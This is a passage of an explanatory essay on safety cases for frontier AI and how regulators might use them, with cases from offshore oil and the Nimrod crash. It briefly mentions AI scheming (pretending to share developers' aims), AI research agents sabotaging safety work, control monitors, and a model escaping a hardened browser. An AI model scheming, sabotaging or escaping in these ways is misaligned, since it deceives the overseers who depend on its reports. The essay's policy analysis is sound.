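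They conclude that nobody should deploy such a system until someone can produce an adequate safety case for it. On this view, the missing science is a reason to hold back the system, not to postpone using safety cases. In a footnote, they consider a possible exception, in which there are good reasons to think a system is safe but nobody can easily write them down. They find it hard to imagine this happening in practice.

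Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that companies probably wouldn't produce strong enough safety cases, or stop if they lacked them. He was writing about "high-assurance" safety cases, which might have to show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is below 0.25%. He put companies' chance of success below 20% if, within four years, they build and use AI that outperforms top human experts.

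Greenblatt's standard is much looser than the sample objective in the GovAI paper. Spread over ten years, 0.25% is a yearly risk of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 2,500 times the paper's limit of 10⁻⁷. The paper's limit also covers far smaller disasters. If a company cannot meet Greenblatt's standard, it cannot meet the paper's sample objective either.

Greenblatt sees two main obstacles. The company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable state hackers, which he thinks no company is likely to manage in four years without crippling its productivity. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. He gave about a 15% chance that all the evidence on scheming would look quite favourable, and even then he would put the probability of scheming at around 3%. Control measures might provide the further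 twelvefold reduction needed to reach 0.25%, but he gave a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible without burdening companies more than they could bear.

AI systems could speed up the safety research. In Greenblatt's optimistic estimate, they would add the equivalent of six years of work. About five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times faster, and the company would first need to show that those systems were not sabotaging the work.

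This argument depends heavily on the short timescale and on how likely scheming seems before any testing. Greenblatt acknowledges the dependence on that initial likelihood, but he thinks experts two to four times as optimistic as he is still could not confidently rule out scheming. He also assumes that governments will not force every developer to wait.

Greenblatt bases his prediction about pausing on competition. Waiting for an adequate case could take many years, and a company that waited alone would lose its place at the frontier. He does not think a comparatively responsible company should usually do this, since it could use its more powerful models to reduce the risks from other developers. He expected companies to continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, but thought some might stop if the risk were above 50%.

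The events of 2026 partly support Greenblatt. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, but OpenAI paused twice. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in August, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The second pause, in September, lasted 11 days. A company will therefore accept a delay of weeks to fix a problem it has found, as Greenblatt predicted, but no company has yet stopped for years because it lacked an argument for safety.

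A newer objection is that safety cases are a poor way to slow development even if companies comply with them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a scheme in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its case for deployment unconvincing. The scheme could act too late, because thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, before the company deploys anything. And since nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a dangerous model, Westover expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgements and approve such models under pressure. Safety cases would then give companies a "stamp of approval" for carrying on. OpenAI's decision to require documentation during training reduces the timing problem but does not address the pressure on reviewers.

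Greenblatt predicts what companies will do, while "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" says what they should do. That difference is a fair defence of the paper on ethical grounds, but the paper recommends a voluntary commitment, which offers little protection if companies drop it when it becomes expensive. The paper has a better defence against Westover, because it warns that using safety cases may be inadvisable if the problems of method and review remain unsolved, since people could rely too much on unreliable conclusions. Auditors who approve cases they cannot properly judge are ignoring this warning.

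### Risk reports as an alternative

Greenblatt also worries that writing a safety case biases researchers, because their task is to argue that the model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. The paper's division of labour and OpenAI's written dissent both partly counter this bias. A dissenter can attack a weak inference in the document, but will find it harder to notice a test that nobody ran because the writers were not looking for bad news.

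Jan Wehner, who collected expert opinions on safety cases, found a similar preference for reporting risks over proving safety. Wehner emailed researchers working on the subject, but only Joshua Clymer and one anonymous expert replied. The other opinions come from published work, including Greenblatt's, so the collection is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

Clymer, who led the earlier paper that classified safety arguments, expected most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them had made him consider failures too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur once millions of people use a system. He thought that companies could already give high assurance against some misuse, such as help with biological weapons. He did not expect high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, although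 he thought that careful developers might become more than 90% confident. He also thought that publishing comprehensive cases was more work than it was worth, and that ordinary safety research inside a company was a better use of time.

For the near term, Clymer prefers risk reports because they take less work and do not make approval a condition of development. Greenblatt prefers them because he expects companies to continue without a strong safety case, and he thinks evidence of danger would then be more useful than a failed attempt to prove safety.

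The anonymous expert took the other side, reasoning that developers want to release potentially unsafe systems and should therefore have to argue that they are safe enough. This is also Buhl and colleagues' best reply. A company that publishes a risk report still has to decide whether to release the system, and it need not explain in the report why the risks are acceptable. It could publish the risks it has found and also require its own staff to defend the decision in a safety case. If they cannot defend it, the company should say so in the risk report.

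## Safety cases or specific rules: the choice for regulators

A company that writes safety cases voluntarily can stop when they become inconvenient, but a government can make them compulsory. Buhl and colleagues describe two ways to do this, which differ in how much power the regulator has.

### Informing the state or checking compliance

In the weaker version, developers must send the regulator a safety case when they release a frontier model, but the regulator cannot penalise them or block the release. Buhl and colleagues see this as an extension of the reporting requirements in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The regulator would learn how the leading companies handle risk and could use that to write rules for less advanced systems. Its staff would also get practice reviewing safety cases before much depended on their judgement. If it became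 clear that future models posed serious risks, the government could add enforcement powers.

In the stronger version, the law requires developers to manage the risks from their systems, and the regulator uses the safety case to judge whether they have done enough. Nuclear power is the usual model. The operator decides how to make the plant safe and writes the safety case, but needs the regulator's approval to get a licence to build or run the plant. A government could also rely on liability instead of licences. After an accident, the safety case would help show whether the developer had been negligent.

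The wording of the legal duty matters too. Hopkins (2012) notes in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that most safety case regimes require operators to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, an operator must take an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The United States had no such duty when an explosion hit BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. Regulators later proposed $87 million in additional fines, partly because older relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP's lawyers replied that the standard was only a recommended practice and that most refineries didn't meet it either. Under a general duty, BP would have had to argue that better valves were not reasonably practicable. An AI developer could use BP's defence even more easily, since the AI industry has few standards.

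### The comparison with specific rules

Specific rules prescribe particular tests or safeguards and leave the developer no choice of method. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases have three advantages over such rules.

Safety cases are more flexible than specific rules. A rule written in 2024 might have required developers to run capture-the-flag exercises, which would reveal little about a model like Astra that can break out of a hardened browser. Safety cases also encourage innovation, because a developer who only has to follow a rule has no incentive to find a better safeguard. And they make the developer responsible for working out what is safe, which is efficient because the developer usually has more information, money and expertise than the regulator.

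The first disadvantage of safety cases is that they tend to be less transparent than rules, which are usually public and short enough for outsiders to read. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator reviewed it properly. British offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change*, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish their review guidance, explain individual decisions and submit to audits.

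Rules are also easier to enforce consistently. The Hazards Forum reports that inspectors have come to different conclusions about the same installation. Following a rule is often cheaper for the developer and gives more legal certainty, although a badly written rule can make the developer pay for useless precautions.

Some factors could favour either approach. Companies can exploit loopholes in a rule, but they can also get a weak safety case past a reviewer whose judgement is subjective. Industry lobbyists may find it easier to influence how a rule is written than to influence the review of many separate cases, but case-by-case review gives officials more room to do favours and may leave them dependent on the industry for their understanding of safety. Rules are expensive for the regulator to write and update but cheap to check, while each safety case needs its own review.

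### Do the conditions favour safety cases?

Buhl and colleagues do not think either approach is always better. They list conditions that favour safety cases and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" argues that good rules are probably hard to specify, because frontier systems are new, change rapidly, have many uses and lack standard designs. The authors also expect developers to remain better informed than regulators, even though several governments have set up AI safety institutes. Some of what developers know is hard to convey in a report. Building frontier systems takes so much computing power, money and expertise that there are probably few enough companies for regulators to review each one individually, though the authors are unsure whether this will last. Companies with those resources should also be able to afford the cost and cope with the legal uncertainty.

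In 2024, "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" rated high risk as only "possible", because experts disagreed about it. That condition looks more likely to hold now that OpenAI has confirmed that one of its models meets its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The last condition is that rules are slow and difficult to change. This depends on the legal system as well as the technology, since an agency can usually revise its guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

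"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" concludes from these conditions that regulators should use safety cases to assess whether deploying a frontier system poses unacceptable risk. The conditions are good reasons to doubt that a regulator could write adequate rules, but they are much weaker evidence that it could judge a safety case. A regulator that knows far less than the developer may fail to spot a bad argument, and if experts don't know which precautions are sufficient, reviewers won't either.

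In a footnote to these conditions, Buhl and colleagues treat the regulator's capacity as neutral between the two approaches, because officials need capacity to write specific rules and to enforce safety cases. But a regulator can borrow experts for a year to draft a rule, whereas it needs permanent staff to review safety cases. They take this problem more seriously later in the paper, where they call an effective review system one of the most important factors in using safety cases well. Their conclusion therefore follows only for a regulator that can carry out the review. Until a regulator can do this, it would be better off collecting safety cases for information.

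### Turning safety cases into rules

Regulators can also combine the two approaches. Buhl and colleagues suggest writing rules for risks that experts understand well, or requiring a few specific safeguards from everyone. They also propose that regulators continuously replace safety cases with rules as the frontier advances. Regulators would identify the best practices from the safety cases for the most advanced systems, then require those practices for later systems with similar capabilities.

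Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into standards. They argue that standards are rigid, that a safety case should change with the system, and that safety case regimes exist because regulators wanted that flexibility. They are criticizing the earlier paper by Clymer and colleagues, and their objection applies less to the GovAI proposal, under which frontier developers would keep writing safety cases.

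Established regimes also mix the two approaches. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, recommended both goals and prescriptive rules for the offshore industry. Hopkins adds that an operator must name in its safety case the technical standards it will follow, which the regulator can then enforce.

The engineers' complaint still has some merit. Two models with similar capabilities may have different safeguards and users, so a precaution that was enough for one may not be enough for the other. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring the precaution as a minimum, without accepting it as proof of safety.

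### The record in other industries

Researchers have very little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence base "poor", even though all three work on safety cases at the University of York. Practitioners often view safety cases favourably, but the main study of their views relies on interviews and earlier literature, which contains little systematic research. Large organisations can't easily run the same project both with and without a safety case, and they rarely share their data. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety methods lack good evidence too. They recommend asking whether a safety case regime works better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances.

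Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is a critic of safety cases. She advised the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending safety cases for American offshore drilling, and then wrote a critical paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In a 2014 post to a safety engineers' mailing list, she said her main objections were that people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers have the same bias. She prefers prescriptive rules based on experience, and notes that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases. In another message, she argued that a company following a required process does not get to choose which evidence to show the regulator.

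Peter Wilkinson, who worked on the British offshore regime and was the principal architect of Australia's offshore safety regulator, disagrees. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. She gives no source, and he says the published North Sea data do not support it. He also thinks submarines are a poor comparison, because one organisation runs a fleet with only a few designs. Offshore installations vary widely and belong to many companies, so it is harder to write detailed rules for them. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review for the British regulator, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. But the review concerned perceived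 benefits, and some companies doubted that these were worth the cost.

Frontier AI resembles the offshore industry more than a submarine fleet, because companies keep changing the design and have little experience on which to base rules. Regulators' limited expertise is a problem even in aviation. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) found that the US aviation regulator delegates much of the work of certifying new aircraft designs to the manufacturers. He argues that regulators of advanced technologies inevitably face limits on what they can judge for themselves. The record therefore doesn't show which approach is safer. Leveson and Wilkinson both take confirmation bias seriously, and Wilkinson's answer is a regulator that rigorously challenges every case.

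### How a defective safety case passed review

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The Nimrod fleet's safety case, finished the year before, should have identified this danger.

In the Nimrod Review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, traced how the failure happened. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two stages of the work but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

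The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft had given the project to a relatively junior person. The team approved BAE's reports without reading them carefully and later classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence company, was supposed to act as independent adviser, but it signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they still assumed this after a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

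Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He also concluded that a careful one would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft, so the disaster is stronger evidence against this safety case than against safety cases in general. Still, a regulator considering safety cases should take into account how easily three organisations turned this one into paperwork.

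According to Hopkins, nobody submitted the Nimrod case to an external regulator. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, along with shorter safety cases written in-house. Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority, whose manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, now uses the Nimrod to teach staff about common mistakes.

### What a regulator would need

Hopkins considers it a serious error to pass a safety case law without creating a competent, independent and well-resourced regulator. The regulator's staff need to talk to company risk managers as equals, so it has to pay them much more than regulators traditionally earn. Buhl and colleagues likewise suggest higher salaries to attract people from the private sector. They want reviewers to have expertise in both AI and risk assessment, enough time for a thorough review, access to the model and the power to demand information.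 The regulator also needs secure storage, since safety cases will contain commercial secrets.

Leveson doubts that there are enough such people. She describes a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were right, he had no answer. An AI regulator would be in the same position if a developer gave it an estimate that the yearly risk of disaster was below 10⁻⁷.

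Staff numbers are probably a smaller obstacle. In 2014, by Leveson's count, Norway had about 100 people with postgraduate-level training overseeing 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector per rig. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so a government could assign many reviewers to each company if it could hire them.

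Under a safety case regime, inspectors read the safety case and visit the site to check that the safeguards it describes work. At an AI company, they might test whether a monitor detects what the developer claims it does, or whether staff can stop a research job as quickly as stated in the safety case. Hopkins also includes workforce participation among the basic features of a safety case regime, and inspectors are supposed to consult elected employee representatives. The same practice at AI companies would let staff raise concerns without going through their managers.

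Third parties can add expertise and independence, but QinetiQ, nominally an independent adviser, provided neither. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave warned organisations not to "outsource" their thinking. A regulator that hires outside experts therefore still needs staff who can question them.

Feakins and colleagues object to reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case, because the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases and these were originally meant to replace safety cases. But the "Risk Case" that Haddon-Cave recommended was a new name for a better safety case, written by the organisation itself. Buhl and colleagues want a counterargument from a third party, which is a different document, so the ministry's decision is little evidence about whether it would work.

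"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" advises governments to start by encouraging companies to share safety cases voluntarily, providing a secure way to receive them, and funding templates, research and independent auditors. Using safety cases to check compliance becomes more appropriate once basic best practices exist and the regulator can review them effectively. Buhl and colleagues also want checks on the reviewers, such as an appeals process or regular audits.

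### What governments have adopted

The UK's AI Security Institute has done more work on the method than any other government body. Buhl worked with it on the template for cyberattacks and on advice about the review process. In 2025 she and three colleagues published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, about how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained through debates between AI systems won't sabotage its work. The institute started as a research body without regulatory powers, so this work has improved the method but hasn't required any company to use it.

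The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus both cite the GovAI paper, but neither is binding. Feakins and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report also repeated Clymer and colleagues' suggestion to review risk cases alongside safety cases. The citations show that the idea of safety cases has reached an influential audience, but they add no evidence that safety cases work.

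European law comes closest to the stronger version of the proposal. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These requirements cover much of what a safety case contains. The main difference from nuclear licensing is that the developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

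California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. The law does not require them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, so they could meet their reporting duties with something closer to a risk report than a safety case.

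Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. An approval requirement alone wouldn't create a safety case regime, since the regulator could decide based on its own tests. Congress would also have to require developers to argue that their models are safe, and fund a regulator able to judge those arguments.

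The name "safety case" may make the approach harder to adopt in the United States. Clymer advises people there to say "risk assessment" instead, because "safety case" recalls nuclear documents of hundreds of pages, slow reviews and a European style of regulation that is unpopular in American politics. The offshore industry had similar difficulties. The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended an approach like the North Sea's, but Hopkins reported in 2012 that little had happened, partly because Americans wrongly thought it meant abandoning prescriptive rules. New American regulation also had to pass a cost-benefit test or justify an exemption, and Hopkins argues in *The cost-benefit hurdle for safety case regulation* that safety case regulation can meet this requirement. A new name might help politically, but a "risk assessment" can describe a danger without arguing that it is acceptable,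 so the law would have to require that argument explicitly.
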